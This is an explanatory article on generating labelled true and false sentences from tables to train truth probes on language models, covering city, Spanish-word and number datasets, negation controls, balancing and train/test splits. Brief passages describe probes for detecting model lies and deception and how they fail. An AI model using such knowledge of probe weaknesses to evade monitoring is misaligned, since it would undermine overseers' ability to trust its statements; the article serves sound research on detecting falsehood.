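# Generating true and false statements from tables to train truth probes on language models

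## Truth probes and the sentences they are trained on

A truth probe is a small classifier that estimates whether a sentence is true from a language model's internal state, meaning the numbers the model computes while processing the sentence. The probe doesn't receive the words themselves. Researchers build these probes because a model's output is a poor guide to the information inside it. Models produce falsehoods in fluent, confident prose, and asking a model what it believes only prompts it to generate another plausible answer, as Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) point out in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*. A dependable probe would let people catch false statements before relying on them.

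To train a probe, researchers need sentences with known labels. They often generate these with a program that fills the empty slots of a fixed sentence, called a frame, with entries from a table or list. The examples below come from *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023), whose datasets many later studies reuse.

| Frame | Sentence | Label |
|---|---|---|
| The city of [city] is in [country]. | The city of Baghdad is in China. | false |
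| The Spanish word '[word]' means '[English word]'. | The Spanish word 'imaginar' means 'to imagine'. | true |
| [x] is larger than [y]. | Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four. | false |

### From a sentence to activations

A language model first splits a text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. It turns each token into a vector (an ordered list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer computes an update for every token from that token's current vector and the vectors at earlier tokens, then adds the update to the token's vector. This running total is called the residual stream. The model uses the final vector at the last token to compute a probability for every possible next token.

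An activation is one of these vectors, at one layer and one token. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the main model in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026), has 32 layers, and each vector has 4,096 numbers. If every word is a single token, "The city of Paris is in France." has eight tokens, counting the full stop, and so 256 activations across the layers. A probe normally takes one of these activations as input.

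Choosing which token's activation to probe is fairly easy, because information flows only forward through a sentence. The activation at "The" in "The earth is round" cannot depend on "round", so any judgement about the whole sentence has to sit at or near the end. Marks and Tegmark tested this by asking a model whether the sentence "The city of Chicago is in Canada" was true or false. They then replaced its activations, one at a time, with the corresponding activations from a run with "Toronto" in place of "Chicago". Replacing those at the last word and the closing full stop pushed the answer from "FALSE" towards "TRUE", which suggests that the model stores something about the full statement there. Most later work reads the activation at the final token.

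Researchers agree less about which layer to probe. Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, chose layer 12 of LLaMA3-8B because the activations for true and false statements were furthest apart there, relative to their spread. Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, compared five layers in each of two 32-layer models and got the best results at layer 16 in one and layer 20 in the other. They had expected the last layer to focus on the next word and the first layers on low-level features of the text. Poulis and colleagues found that the best layer varies with the kind of statement, so they train a separate probe at every layer.

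### The linear probe

The linear probe came from research on image recognition. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, compared their probes to thermometers that take readings at many places in a network without influencing it. The network stays frozen, and only the probe's own weights change during training. For a yes-or-no property such as truth, the probe is

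p = sigmoid(w·x + b), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Here x is the activation, w is a list of weights of the same length, and b is a single number. The product w·x multiplies each number in x by its weight and adds up the results. The sigmoid function maps w·x + b to a number p between 0 and 1, with a total of 0 giving 0.5, and the researcher treats p as the probability that the sentence is true. Training uses logistic regression to adjust w and b so that p moves towards 1 for the true sentences and towards 0 for the false ones.

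In a toy model whose activations contain only two numbers, every true sentence in the training set might give an activation near (1, 2), and every false one an activation near (−1, −2). Training could then produce w = (1, 2) and b = 0. For a true sentence, w·x is about 1×1 + 2×2 = 5, and p is about 0.993. For a false sentence, w·x is about −5, and p is about 0.007. Plotted, w is an arrow pointing from the false activations to the true ones, and the probe measures how far along the arrow an activation lies. In a real model the arrow has thousands of dimensions, and researchers call it a truth direction. Logistic regression is one way to find such a direction. Another is the mean-difference probe, which takes the arrow from the average false activation to the average true one.

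Azaria and Mitchell's classifier was a small neural network with three hidden layers. Most later work uses linear probes, partly because a more flexible classifier can learn the task itself instead of detecting what the language model already represents. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), a review of the method, describes a test in which Hewitt and Liang trained probes on random labels to see how well they could memorise them. Non-linear probes, unlike linear probes, tended to score almost as well on the random labels as on the real ones. Using a linear probe to detect truth also seems to sacrifice little performance. In a comparison of four types of probe in *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026), logistic regression and another linear method scored highest, and a small neural network did worse.

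### Scoring a probe

Researchers score a probe on sentences held out from training, because a linear classifier with fewer training sentences than dimensions can almost always find weights that reproduce any labels, even random ones. For example, the city set of Poulis and colleagues has 1,116 training sentences, while each activation contains 4,096 numbers. They hold out 478 other sentences for scoring. Marks and Tegmark hold out 20% of each set.

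The simplest score is accuracy, the share of held-out sentences that the probe classifies correctly at a threshold of p = 0.5. Most sets contain equal numbers of true and false sentences, so guessing gives 50%. Azaria and Mitchell tested each probe on a topic left out of its training data and reached an average of 71% with the model OPT-6.7b and 83% with LLaMA2-7b. Prompting OPT-6.7b to judge the sentences, with five worked examples, gave about 54%. Accuracy varied widely between topics. With LLaMA2-7b, the probe correctly classified 92% of the sentences about cities but only 69% of those about chemical elements.

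Accuracy also depends on where the dividing line falls, and a line that suits the training sentences may not suit new ones. Suppose that a change of topic adds (2, 2) to every activation in the toy model. True sentences now lie at (3, 4), with w·x = 11, and false ones at (1, 0), with w·x = 1 and p = 0.73. The probe labels every sentence true, so its accuracy falls to 50%, but each true sentence still scores higher than each false one. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures this ranking. It is the chance that the probe scores a random true sentence above a random false one. Guessing gives 0.5, a perfect ranking, as here, gives 1, and ranking every pair the wrong way round gives 0.

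The gap between accuracy and AUROC also appears outside toy examples. Azaria and Mitchell tested their classifier on 245 sentences that OPT-6.7b itself had written. Using the model's last layer, the classifier had an accuracy of 62% and an AUROC of 0.76. They then used some of the sentences to choose a new threshold, raising it from 0.5 to about 0.87, and accuracy on the rest rose to 71%.

Held-out sentences from the same set differ from the training sentences only in the particular cities or words. A harder test is transfer, in which the researcher trains a probe on one set, such as sentences about cities, and tests it on another, such as sentences about Spanish words. The probe should still work on the new set if it detects truth, but not if it detects some peculiarity of city sentences.

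### Truth and its correlates

Training any truth probe finds whatever separates the true sentences from the false ones in its training set. That may be truth, or it may be something that merely correlates with truth in those sentences. A probe can score well on held-out sentences of the same kind in either case, so it matters whether it transfers to other kinds.

Suppose the first number in the toy model tracks truth, while the second tracks whether the city and the country belong together, whatever the sentence claims about them. The second number is then an association feature. In plain affirmative sentences the two numbers always agree, since a true sentence pairs a city with its own country. The city set therefore can't reveal that the probe w = (1, 2) weights association twice as heavily as truth. Inserting "not" makes the two numbers disagree.

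| Sentence | Label | Activation | w·x + b | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The city of Paris is in France. | true | (1, 2) | 5 | 0.99 |
| The city of Paris is in Italy. | false | (−1, −2) | −5 | 0.01 |
| The city of Paris is not in Italy. | true | (1, −2) | −3 | 0.05 |
| The city of Paris is not in France. | false | (−1, 2) | 3 | 0.95 |

On the first two sentences the AUROC is 1, and on the last two it is 0.

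Probes trained on affirmative sentences have failed on negated ones. Levinstein and Herrmann rebuilt Azaria and Mitchell's classifier for LLaMA 30b and trained it on affirmative sentences. On a new topic, scientific facts, its accuracy was 81% to 83%, depending on the layer, but on negated versions of the facts it was 37% to 41%, which is worse than chance. They concluded that the classifier had probably picked up some other feature that correlates with truth in the training sets. Poulis and colleagues found a cleaner inversion in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, where a probe trained on city sentences has an AUROC near 0 on their negations between layers 4 and 10. The inversion disappears in the middle layers, so the same training sentences can yield probes for different things at different depths.

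Besides association, a probe might be detecting how likely a sentence is as text, since true sentences tend to be more likely. Marks and Tegmark found that the probability LLaMA-2-70B assigns to their sentences correlated with truth at 0.85 for the cities and 0.95 for the Spanish words, so a high score on those sets might not show that a probe detects truth. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) applies probes trained on Marks and Tegmark's statements to models playing a character. Its limitations section includes the possibility that the probes may track coherence or likelihood rather than belief.

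In related research on detecting deception, some probes are trained on examples in which the model was instructed to be either honest or deceptive. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) includes a control in which the responses state no value at all, so none is more of a lie than another. The probes still separated the two instructions, so a high score on that task does not by itself show that a probe detects lies.

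Even if a probe does detect the property it is named for, its success shows only that the activations contain the information. Belinkov stresses that the model may not use that information to produce its output. Finding out whether it does requires changing the activations and measuring the effect on the output.

### How the field got here

Azaria and Mitchell trained a classifier in 2023 and argued from its results that a model's activations contain a general signal of truth. Levinstein and Herrmann challenged this the same year with tests on negated sentences. Marks and Tegmark responded with cleaner datasets, including negated ones, and found that in larger models a linear probe could also work on quite different sentences (preprint 2023, conference paper 2024). Bürger and colleagues then traced the negation failures to two directions in the activations, a general one and one that reverses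 its meaning when a sentence contains "not". Later work has mostly tested the limits of these probes. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025), Haller and colleagues corrupted the input statements and found the probes more fragile than previously assumed. Poulis and colleagues reported in 2026 that probes work well when a statement needs only a recalled fact, and break down when the model has to count or calculate in several steps. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) tested eight earlier probes on conversations in which the model plays a persona at odds with the facts. One of the eight was trained only on plain factual statements, and it can perform poorly on chats.

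### Why tables and frames

Much of this evidence rests on sentences generated from tables, largely for practical reasons. A table that lists the country of each city also determines which city sentences are true, while sentences from other sources need people to check them. For their set of scientific facts, Azaria and Mitchell asked ChatGPT for well-known facts and their opposites, had two annotators verify the answers, and dropped 48 items that at least one annotator questioned. Three judges used web searches to label the 245 sentences generated by OPT-6.7b, but some labels remained doubtful. All three marked as false the claim that Lima gets an average of one hour of sunshine a day, which Azaria and Mitchell note is true in winter. FEVER, a large existing set of claims for fact-checking, did not suit Azaria and Mitchell because it pairs each claim with a passage of evidence, and they wanted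 sentences that are plainly true or false without one.

Simplicity also matters because if a model has never learned a fact, its activations cannot contain a signal of whether a sentence about it is true. A probe that failed on such a sentence would reveal nothing about how models represent truth. Marks and Tegmark wanted to separate whether a model knows a fact from how it represents truth, so they restricted their own sets to uncontroversial statements that the models very likely handle correctly. City locations and common Spanish words meet that condition. So do comparisons of two-digit numbers, at least for models of reasonable size.

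A probe with thousands of weights needs many examples, and a frame can also produce as many as the table allows. Marks and Tegmark's sets include about 1,500 city sentences and 1,980 number comparisons. Azaria and Mitchell's collection has 6,084 sentences, and those on five of its six topics were generated from tables. Extracting the activations takes little compute. Bürger and colleagues processed about 45,000 statements on a single graphics card in under two hours.

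## Turning a table into labelled sentences

A generator starts with a table in which each row describes one thing and each column holds one kind of fact about it. Given a row for Baghdad with "Iraq" in the country column, the generator can write "The city of Baghdad is in Iraq." and label it true. To make a false sentence, it replaces "Iraq" with an entry from another row, such as "China". The code takes only a few lines, and most of the judgement goes into choosing the table, deciding which rows to keep, wording the sentence template, and deleting sentences that come out wrong.

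### City sentences

Marks and Tegmark built their city set from GeoNames, a public database of place names. They started with its list of cities that have more than 1,000 inhabitants, and kept a city only if

- its population was above 500,000,
- no other listed city had the same name,
- it lay in one of the widely recognised countries on a list that they had drawn up, and
- it was not a city-state.

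Cities that share a name would produce wrong labels. India and Pakistan each have a large city called Hyderabad, so from a table that listed only the Indian one, the program could write "The city of Hyderabad is in Pakistan." and label it false. City-states are a problem because a model could judge "The city of Singapore is in Singapore." by matching one word to another. The population threshold makes it likely that a model has learned where each city is. Restricting the countries avoids most but not all border disputes. One of Marks and Tegmark's examples of a true sentence places Sevastopol, which Russia has controlled since 2014, in Ukraine.

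In the sentence frame, "The city of" makes clear that a name such as Phoenix refers to a place, and the full stop gives the probe the same final token in every sentence.

Each city yields one true sentence and one false one. The set has 1,496 sentences by Bürger and colleagues' count, so 748 cities passed the filters. Since every city appears once with each label, its name alone gives a probe no information about the label. Marks and Tegmark drew the wrong countries in proportion to how often each one appears in the true sentences, so that a country's name would not give the label away either. In pseudocode, the procedure is roughly this:

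```
set the random seed

table = GeoNames cities where
          population > 500,000
          and country is on the list of recognised countries
          and city is not a city-state
drop every city whose name occurs more than once in table

for each (city, country) in table:
    output "The city of {city} is in {country}."   label: true

    repeat
        wrong = country of a random row in table
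    until wrong is not country
    output "The city of {city} is in {wrong}."     label: false
```

Picking a random row draws countries by frequency, so a country with 100 cities in the table comes up 100 times as often as a country with one. The seed in the first line is a number that fixes the random choices, so the program draws the same wrong countries on every run. Marks and Tegmark do not mention a seed in their description of the dataset.

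Marks and Tegmark also don't specify the order of the filters. Paris in Texas has more than 20,000 inhabitants, so it belongs on the GeoNames list. If the program compared names before applying the population threshold, it would discard the French Paris as a duplicate. Poulis and colleagues, who reuse the dataset, give "The city of Paris is in France." as an example, which suggests that Marks and Tegmark compared names only among the large cities. The pseudocode therefore applies the population threshold first. The other order would produce a smaller table and different sentences.

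Other researchers have chosen their cities differently. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) uses 1,400 city names, 700 from the most populous cities and 700 sampled at random from the rest. It keeps names shared by several cities and lists a separate pair for each country that has a city of that name. This saves rows, but the program then has to check a wrong country against every correct one. The frame is "The city of [city] is located in [country].", without the first three words when the name already contains "City", as in Guatemala City. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) gives a population threshold of 30,000 for its city sentences, against Marks and Tegmark's 500,000. A lower threshold adds rows, including places that a model may have learned nothing about.

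### Spanish words and number comparisons

For their Spanish set, Marks and Tegmark began with a list of common Spanish words and their English translations. They gave half of the words the correct translation and the other half a random wrong one from the same list, as in "The Spanish word 'silla' means 'neighbor'." ("Silla" means "chair".) Unlike the cities, each Spanish word therefore appears with only one label. Because the list contains verbs, such as "to imagine", as well as nouns, the random draw can also pair a noun with a verb. A probe might then detect the grammatical mismatch instead of the false translation.

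A program can't reliably tell whether a translation is wrong, because many words have several meanings. "Banco" means both "bank" and "bench", so a program using a table that lists only "bank" would label "bench" as false. Marks, who speaks Spanish, checked the sentences by hand and deleted those whose Spanish word had several viable translations or was otherwise ambiguous. The final set has 354 sentences, less than a quarter as many as the city set.

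The number comparisons need neither a table of facts nor a hand check, because the program can work out the label itself. Marks and Tegmark used the frame "[x] is larger than [y]." with numbers from fifty-one to ninety-nine, written as words. That range contains 49 numbers. They left out multiples of ten (sixty, seventy, eighty and ninety), which leaves 45, all with the same two-part form, such as "sixty-one". The two numbers in a sentence must differ, so there are 45 choices for x and 44 for y:

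45 × 44 = 1,980 sentences.

Every pair of numbers appears in both orders, once in a true sentence and once in a false one, so 990 of the 1,980 sentences are true. Changing "larger" to "smaller" gives a second set with every label reversed.

Marks and Tegmark restricted the range of numbers to make their plots clearer. They plotted the activations in two dimensions using principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of vectors varies most. LLaMA-13B represents the size of a number along a direction in its activations, but the scale is uneven, with one and ten considerably farther apart than fifty and sixty. If the sentences included small numbers, the main directions would mostly show how big the numbers were and would hide the difference between true and false sentences. The restriction isn't essential to the method, because a probe's training set doesn't have to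 produce a readable plot. But a probe trained on these sentences gets no examples that compare small numbers, such as three and eight.

Once a program has a set of labelled sentences, it can combine them into longer ones and compute the new labels. Marks and Tegmark joined pairs of city sentences in the frame "It is the case both that [statement 1] and that [statement 2].", which is true only if both parts are true. If half of the parts were true, and the program paired them at random, only a quarter of the combined sentences would be true. The program therefore makes each part true with probability 1/√2, or about 0.71, because

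(1/√2) × (1/√2) = 1/2.

A sentence with "or" is false only when both parts are false, so each part is false with probability 1/√2 and true with probability 1 − 1/√2, or about 0.29. Each of the two sets has 1,500 sentences, half of them true on average. In both sets, whether the first part is true gives no information about whether the second is.

### Azaria and Mitchell's five tables

Azaria and Mitchell had used tables earlier, with more topics and less filtering. The table below lists the five topics for which they generated sentences this way. The share of true sentences comes from *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues, 2025), which repeated Azaria and Mitchell's experiments.

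| Topic | Source of the table | Sentences | True | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | SimpleMaps | 1,458 | 50% | Oranjestad is a city in Aruba |
| Inventions | Wikipedia's list of inventors | 876 | 53% | Grace Hopper invented the COBOL programming language |
| Chemical elements | PubChem's periodic table | 930 | 50% | Indium is in the Lanthanide group |
| Animals | National Geographic Kids | 1,008 | 50% | The llama has a diet of herbivore |
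| Companies | Top 200 of the Forbes Global 2000, 2022 | 1,200 | 50% | Meta Platforms has headquarters in United States |

Each source table gives several properties for every item. The table of elements, for example, lists each element's atomic number, symbol, standard state, group and one distinctive fact, which for hydrogen is that it is the most abundant element in the universe. To write a true sentence, the program takes an element and one of its properties, as in "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 1". To write a false one, it picks another row at random and uses that row's value instead, as in "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 34". If the two rows have the same value, it picks again until the value differs.

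A topic therefore mixes several frames, one or more for each property, whereas each of Marks and Tegmark's sets has a single frame. The sizes fit this procedure. With one true and one false sentence for each of five properties, 93 elements would give the 930 sentences about elements, and the 186 about element symbols that Bürger and colleagues used are exactly a fifth of these. The 1,200 company sentences work out to six for each of 200 companies, enough for a true and a false sentence about three properties. Bürger and colleagues also took 164 sentences about the classes of animals and 406 about the home countries of inventors from the collection, so that each of their sets had one frame.

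Table entries don't always fit a fixed sentence frame. "The llama has a diet of herbivore" expresses a true fact but isn't normal English. Some entries are whole descriptions, and swapping them produces obviously false sentences. One sentence in the animal set gives the whale a long snout, large ears and the ability to dig for termites. A probe trained on such sentences can succeed by detecting absurdity, which is easier than detecting an ordinary mistake. Servedio and colleagues criticise the set on these grounds and replace the random entries with wrong ones that a language model rates as plausible.

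### What makes a table suitable

For the labels to be right, each row needs exactly one correct value in the column that fills the frame. The countries of cities meet this condition once city names shared between countries are removed, and so do the atomic numbers of elements, but many other columns don't. Azaria and Mitchell's program checks only that the new value differs from the old one, and a different value can still make the sentence true. Servedio and colleagues list "The crocodile has a habitat of various." among the original false sentences. It is bad English, and it is hard to call false because crocodiles live in rivers, swamps and coastal waters.

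Wrong labels are harder to catch in a large table, because nobody can read every sentence. In *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, Wu and Wei (2026) generated up to a million labelled sentences from Wikidata5M, a large public collection of facts, each made up of a subject, a relation and an object. The sentences cover 37 relations, from birthplaces to political parties. To make a false sentence, they replace the object with one that is true of somebody else, turning "Bruce Darnell served in United States Army" into the same claim about the Marine Corps. A person has only one birthplace, so a different one is sure to be wrong. But somebody can serve in two branches of the armed forces or belong to two parties over a lifetime, and if the collection records only one, this method may label a true sentence false.

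Columns also differ in how many values they can take. Azaria and Mitchell's city topic includes sentences that say whether a name belongs to a city or a country, so there are only two possible values. An element's standard state has three (solid, liquid or gas), while a city could be in any of about 200 countries. Servedio and colleagues argue that sentences with few possible values are easier to judge, so a topic's accuracy partly depends on which columns its table has. When they rebuilt the city topic, they kept only the sentences that say which country a city is in.

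The model may not know the facts in the table. Azaria and Mitchell suspected that this explained why their classifier did better on cities and companies than on elements and animals. They thought the models' training text probably contained a lot about cities and companies, but little about any except the most common elements and animals. They did not test this, and the difference in accuracy could also come from the frames or the number of possible values, which vary between topics too.

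Researchers have tried several ways to remove facts that a model may not have learned. Marks and Tegmark set a minimum population for cities, as an outside measure of how well known they are. *Localizing Lying in Llama* (2023) has LLaMA-2-7b-chat label each of Azaria and Mitchell's sentences as true or false, and keeps a sentence only if the model gives the correct label a probability above 0.85. Its experiments use LLaMA-2-70b-chat, a model ten times larger, on the assumption that it has also learned what the smaller model has. This test is stricter than a population threshold, but it keeps only sentences that a model already labels correctly, so a probe trained on them might look more dependable than it would be on facts for which the model's answers are less certain.

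Servedio and colleagues select facts without asking the model questions. They fill the frame with every value in the column and compute the perplexity of each resulting sentence. Perplexity is lower when the model assigns the text a higher probability. They keep a fact only if the true sentence is among those with the lowest perplexity, with a cut-off that scales with the number of possible values. With 200 possible countries and a 10% cut-off, for example, the true sentence about a city would have to rank in the top 20. This method favours true sentences that are likely as text, and truth probes already risk confusing truth with likelihood. Servedio and colleagues reduce the difference in likelihood between true and false sentences by choosing plausible false entries.

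Finally, a table needs enough rows. Wu and Wei tested a probe that reads every layer of a model and scores every token. It needed about 8,200 labelled sentences to get halfway from guessing to its best score on the smallest Qwen2.5 model, which has 0.5 billion parameters, but only 240 on the largest, which has 72 billion. Even with a million labels, the probe did better on the larger model, with an AUROC of about 0.94 against 0.82. A table of several hundred cities may therefore be enough for a large model and much too small for a small one. Wu and Wei's sentences are more varied than city sentences, though, and a probe that reads only the last token gets close to its best score with fewer labels.

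### Reusing and regenerating the sets

Most later studies have reused the finished sentences, although a generator should in principle let anyone reproduce a set or make a bigger one. Azaria and Mitchell published their sentences and shared their code and tables with Servedio and colleagues on request. The code sets no random seed, so each run draws different false entries. Servedio and colleagues therefore could not recreate the original sentences and used the published ones.

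With the published set, they trained 20 classifiers for each layer, where Azaria and Mitchell had trained three. The best average accuracies, 82.8% for LLaMA2-7b and 71.1% for OPT-6.7b, were both within 0.2 percentage points of the original ones. This suggests that the results don't depend on the random weights with which a classifier starts its training, but they might still depend on the particular false sentences that the program drew. Testing that would require running the generator several times and comparing the scores, which is possible even without a seed.

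The size of Azaria and Mitchell's set has changed. *Weakly Supervised Detection of Hallucinations in LLM Activations* (2023) used a copy that Azaria and Mitchell provided before they released the data. After duplicates were removed, that copy had 7,573 sentences about cities, compared with 1,458 in the published set. The other five topics were the same size in both. The reason for the cut is unclear, but it may have been to balance the topics, since cities would have made up 62% of the collection at the earlier size and make up 24% now. Results on cities from the advance copy are not directly comparable with later ones.

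Marks and Tegmark also released finished sentences with *The Geometry of Truth*. The paper's code repository includes instructions for computing a model's activations on sets selected by name, such as the cities and their negations. The documented files train probes, test transfer, change activations and draw plots, but none of them generates the sentences. To add cities, a user would have to write a new generator from the paper's description and decide on a list of recognised countries and an order for the filters.

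## Controls that a generator makes possible

A probe can use any cue that separates the true sentences from the false ones. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) notes that in natural writing, truth varies along with style, topic and how often things appear in the training text. To avoid these cues, it trains models on an artificial world where each subject has exactly one correct attribute. Such cues can also predict the labels in published test sets. *Judging by the Cover* (2026) trained a classifier on six surface features of the answers in HaluEval QA, a collection of correct and made-up answers, and reached an AUROC of 0.973, apparently because the two kinds of answer differ in length. Wu and Wei tested a classifier that used only the words and word pairs in a text on 14 public safety datasets, and its AUROC ranged from 0.70 to 1.00.

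A frame removes most of these cues, because the true and the false sentence about Baghdad differ only in the country. A generator can make each of the few remaining cues carry little or no information about the label.

### Matching the false countries to the true ones

Marks and Tegmark draw wrong countries in proportion to their frequency, which makes a country's name a weaker clue to the label but doesn't balance the countries exactly.

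Suppose a table lists ten cities, six in China and one each in France, Iraq, Kenya and Peru. The program writes six true sentences that end in "China". False sentences that end in "China" can only be about the other four cities. If the program chooses evenly among the four wrong countries for each of these cities, it picks China a quarter of the time, which gives an average of 4 × 1/4 = 1 false sentence ending in "China". If it instead picks a random row from the nine outside the city's own country, it picks a Chinese city six times out of nine, which gives an average of 4 × 6/9 ≈ 2.7.

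| How the program draws the wrong country | True sentences ending in "China" | False sentences ending in "China" (average) | Accuracy of answering "true" only for "China" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly from the other countries | 6 | 1 | 75% |
| In proportion to frequency | 6 | 2.7 | 67% |

Guessing would give 50%, so the proportional draw removes only a third of the advantage here. The mismatch comes from excluding the true country. Marks and Tegmark's description doesn't mention this exclusion, but a generator needs it. Without it, an average of six false sentences would end in "China", the same number as among the true sentences, but 3.6 of those six would be about Chinese cities, so they would be true but labeled false.

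For a table of N cities, with n_c of them in country c, a city in country d receives c as its wrong country with probability n_c / (N − n_d). Adding this up over all the cities outside c gives

average number of false sentences ending in c = n_c × (sum, over every other country d, of n_d / (N − n_d)).

There are n_c true sentences ending in c, so the match is exact when the sum in brackets equals 1. For China in the ten-city table, the sum is 4 × 1/9, or 0.44. It equals 1 if every country has the same number of cities, and it is close to 1 if no country has a large share. If one country had a fifth of the cities and the rest were spread thinly over many others, about 80 false sentences would end in that country for every 100 true ones, and about 105 would end in each of the others for every 100 true ones.

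A generator can also make each country appear equally often in true and false statements, by shuffling the country column and then swapping entries until no city has its own country. This works only if no country holds more than half of the cities. With six Chinese cities in the ten-city table, only four entries would name another country, which is too few for the six.

Matching blocks every cue in the country's name, including its length and token count, but not cues that depend on both names, such as the association between a city and its own country or similarities in spelling. Wu and Wei drop facts in which subject and object share a word. Even so, a classifier that reads one sentence at a time reached an AUROC of 0.85 on their sentences about given names and 0.61 on those about subclasses. One of the false sentences gives Genichi Kawakami the first name Angelo, where the true one has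 Gen'ichi, so spelling alone is enough to tell which is true. Wu and Wei noticed this cue and kept both relations in their test set.

### Splitting by sentence or by city

Matching balances the whole set of sentences, but splitting it into training and test sets can upset the balance. Marks and Tegmark hold out a random 20% of the sentences, so the true and false sentences about a city often end up in different sets.

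Suppose a probe learns only which label each city had in training. About 299 of the 1,496 city sentences are held out. For roughly 239 of them, the other sentence about the same city is in the training data with the opposite label, so the probe gets them wrong. The cities in the remaining 60 sentences weren't in the training data, so the probe guesses and gets about half right. Its accuracy is about 30 out of 299, or 10%.

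A real probe also uses other information, so its score won't fall that far, but memorising cities can only lower it. Yen (2026), in *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict*, measured the same effect in a probe that detects whether a passage conflicts with what the model has learned. The training examples come in pairs, one with a conflict and one without. At layer 8, accuracy was 24% under a random split by row and 56% when Yen kept each pair together. Researchers often pick a layer by comparing held-out accuracy, and Yen concludes that this method is unusable when the split separates the pairs.

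More often, overlap between training and test data inflates scores. ScientistQA has several questions about each person, and *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) compared random splits with a protocol that keeps each person's questions together. On Llama, a small neural network scored 0.904 with the random split and 0.765 with the grouped one, although the two protocols also differed in another way. A second method changed much less, from 0.917 to 0.908. Memorising a person helps if the questions about that person tend to have the same label. In the city set, each city's two labels are always opposite, so dividing a city's statements between training and test data makes a probe look worse than it is.

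Keeping both sentences about a city on the same side of the train/test split solves this problem, but countries can still cause a similar one. The forum post *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features?* describes probes trained on city sentences and their negations, using a copy of LLaMA-2-13B with shuffled weights. Some of these probes scored below 50%. The experimenter wasn't sure why, but suggested that a word such as "India" could be the cause. If ten sentences mention India and five are true, a random split might put all five true ones and three of the false ones into training. A probe that learns to answer "true" for India then gets both held-out sentences wrong. Any tilt in the training data produces the opposite tilt in the test data because the full set is balanced. With 5,120 weights and about 2,400 training sentences, the probes could fit such accidental patterns.

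A generator can prevent this by choosing the held-out cities so that each country is true equally often on both sides. Another participant proposed drawing both the training and the test sentences from the full set with replacement, which removes the opposite tilt but lets some sentences appear on both sides. Wu and Wei hold out whole relations, so a probe trained on birthplaces might be tested on spouses. Their test sentences share neither a frame nor a kind of fact with the training sentences. This tests transfer, and a low score could mean either that the probe learned a shortcut or that the model represents the two kinds of fact differently.

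No split can expose a shortcut that works equally well on the training and test data. Association is one such shortcut because it predicts the label of every affirmative city sentence, whichever cities are held out.

### Negated copies and paired opposites

To remove the association between city and country as a cue, Marks and Tegmark add a negated copy of the set, in which "The city of Baghdad is in China." becomes "The city of Baghdad is not in China." and changes from false to true. Each city-country pair now appears once in a true sentence and once in a false one, so association predicts the label no better than chance. The word "not" doesn't predict it either, because half of the sentences with "not" are true, as are half of those without it.

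Marks and Tegmark put the argument in terms of two features. The first, f+, correlates positively with truth in both sets, while the second, f−, correlates positively with truth in one set and negatively in the other. For statements about cities and their negations, f+ could be truth itself and f− the close association between, for example, Beijing and China. If f+ varies much more than f− in the activations, true and false sentences should separate in the same direction in both sets, and if f− varies much more, they should separate in opposite directions.

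The toy model from the beginning, whose two numbers track truth and association, shows why. The average true activation minus the average false one is (2, 4) for affirmative sentences and (2, −4) for negated ones. In general, the two differences are (a, b) and (a, −b), where a measures the strength of truth and b that of association. Multiplying them number by number and adding up gives

a × a + b × (−b) = a² − b².

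The dot product of the two arrows is positive if truth is stronger than association, which means that the arrows point in broadly the same direction. It is negative if association is stronger, as in the toy model, where it is 4 − 16 = −12. If truth and association are equally strong, it is zero and the arrows are at right angles.

Marks and Tegmark saw all three patterns in LLaMA-2-13B. City sentences and their negations separate in opposite directions in the early layers. The directions are roughly at right angles at layer 12 and line up in later layers. One interpretation they offer is that the model first computes something like association and later a more abstract feature that fits both sets.

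A probe trained on both sets at once can avoid association at any of these layers if the activations also contain a truth signal. In the toy model, the true activations of the two sets, (1, 2) and (1, −2), average (1, 0), and the false ones average (−1, 0). A mean-difference probe takes the direction (2, 0), which has no association component. This cancellation requires association to be equally strong in both sets. If it were half as strong in the negated sentences, the direction would be (2, 1), and the probe would still depend partly on association.

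The number comparisons have a different shortcut. "Ninety-nine is larger than [y]." is true for every other number in the set, and "Fifty-one is larger than [y]." is always false. A probe that answers "true" whenever the first number is in the upper half of the range would be right for 76% of the sentences. Adding the set with "smaller" reduces this to 50% over the two sets, because a large first number makes a sentence with "larger" likely to be true and one with "smaller" equally likely to be false. A probe that reads both numbers but ignores the word between them also gets 50%, because each ordered pair appears in one true sentence and one false one.

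Probes trained on both members of such a pair transferred better to other sets, as Marks and Tegmark expected. Pairing still allows some shortcuts that combine two cues. A sentence in the city set or its negated copy is true if either the city and country belong together or the sentence contains "not", but not both. This relation is called XOR (exclusive or). A probe that read this XOR would score 100% on the combined set, but it might have nothing to read in a number comparison. In the forum discussion, one participant suggested that a model might compute this XOR to handle "not", and the experimenter thought the hypothesis sensible.

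The post also raises a problem with features that never vary in the training data. Suppose a model represents the XOR of "true" and "about geography", and the training data contains only sentences about the locations of cities. All of these are about geography, so the XOR is the reverse of truth, and a probe can use it as readily as truth itself. On any other topic the XOR agrees with truth, so the weight that the probe learned for it has the wrong sign. Adding negated copies doesn't help, because they are about geography too. The post concludes that the training data would have to vary in every feature that the model represents linearly.

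People who replied doubted that the problem is so severe. One argued that models probably represent such combinations more weakly than basic features, because otherwise probes would fail on new data much more often than they do. Another trained probes on a different model to detect whether a text began with "Alice" or "Bob", whether a review was positive, and the XOR of the two. The probes for the two basic features exceeded 90% accuracy, while the XOR probe reached at most 75%. Even 75% is weak evidence of an XOR feature, since a probe that computes "or" gives the same answer as XOR in three of the four possible cases.

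### Joining two statements

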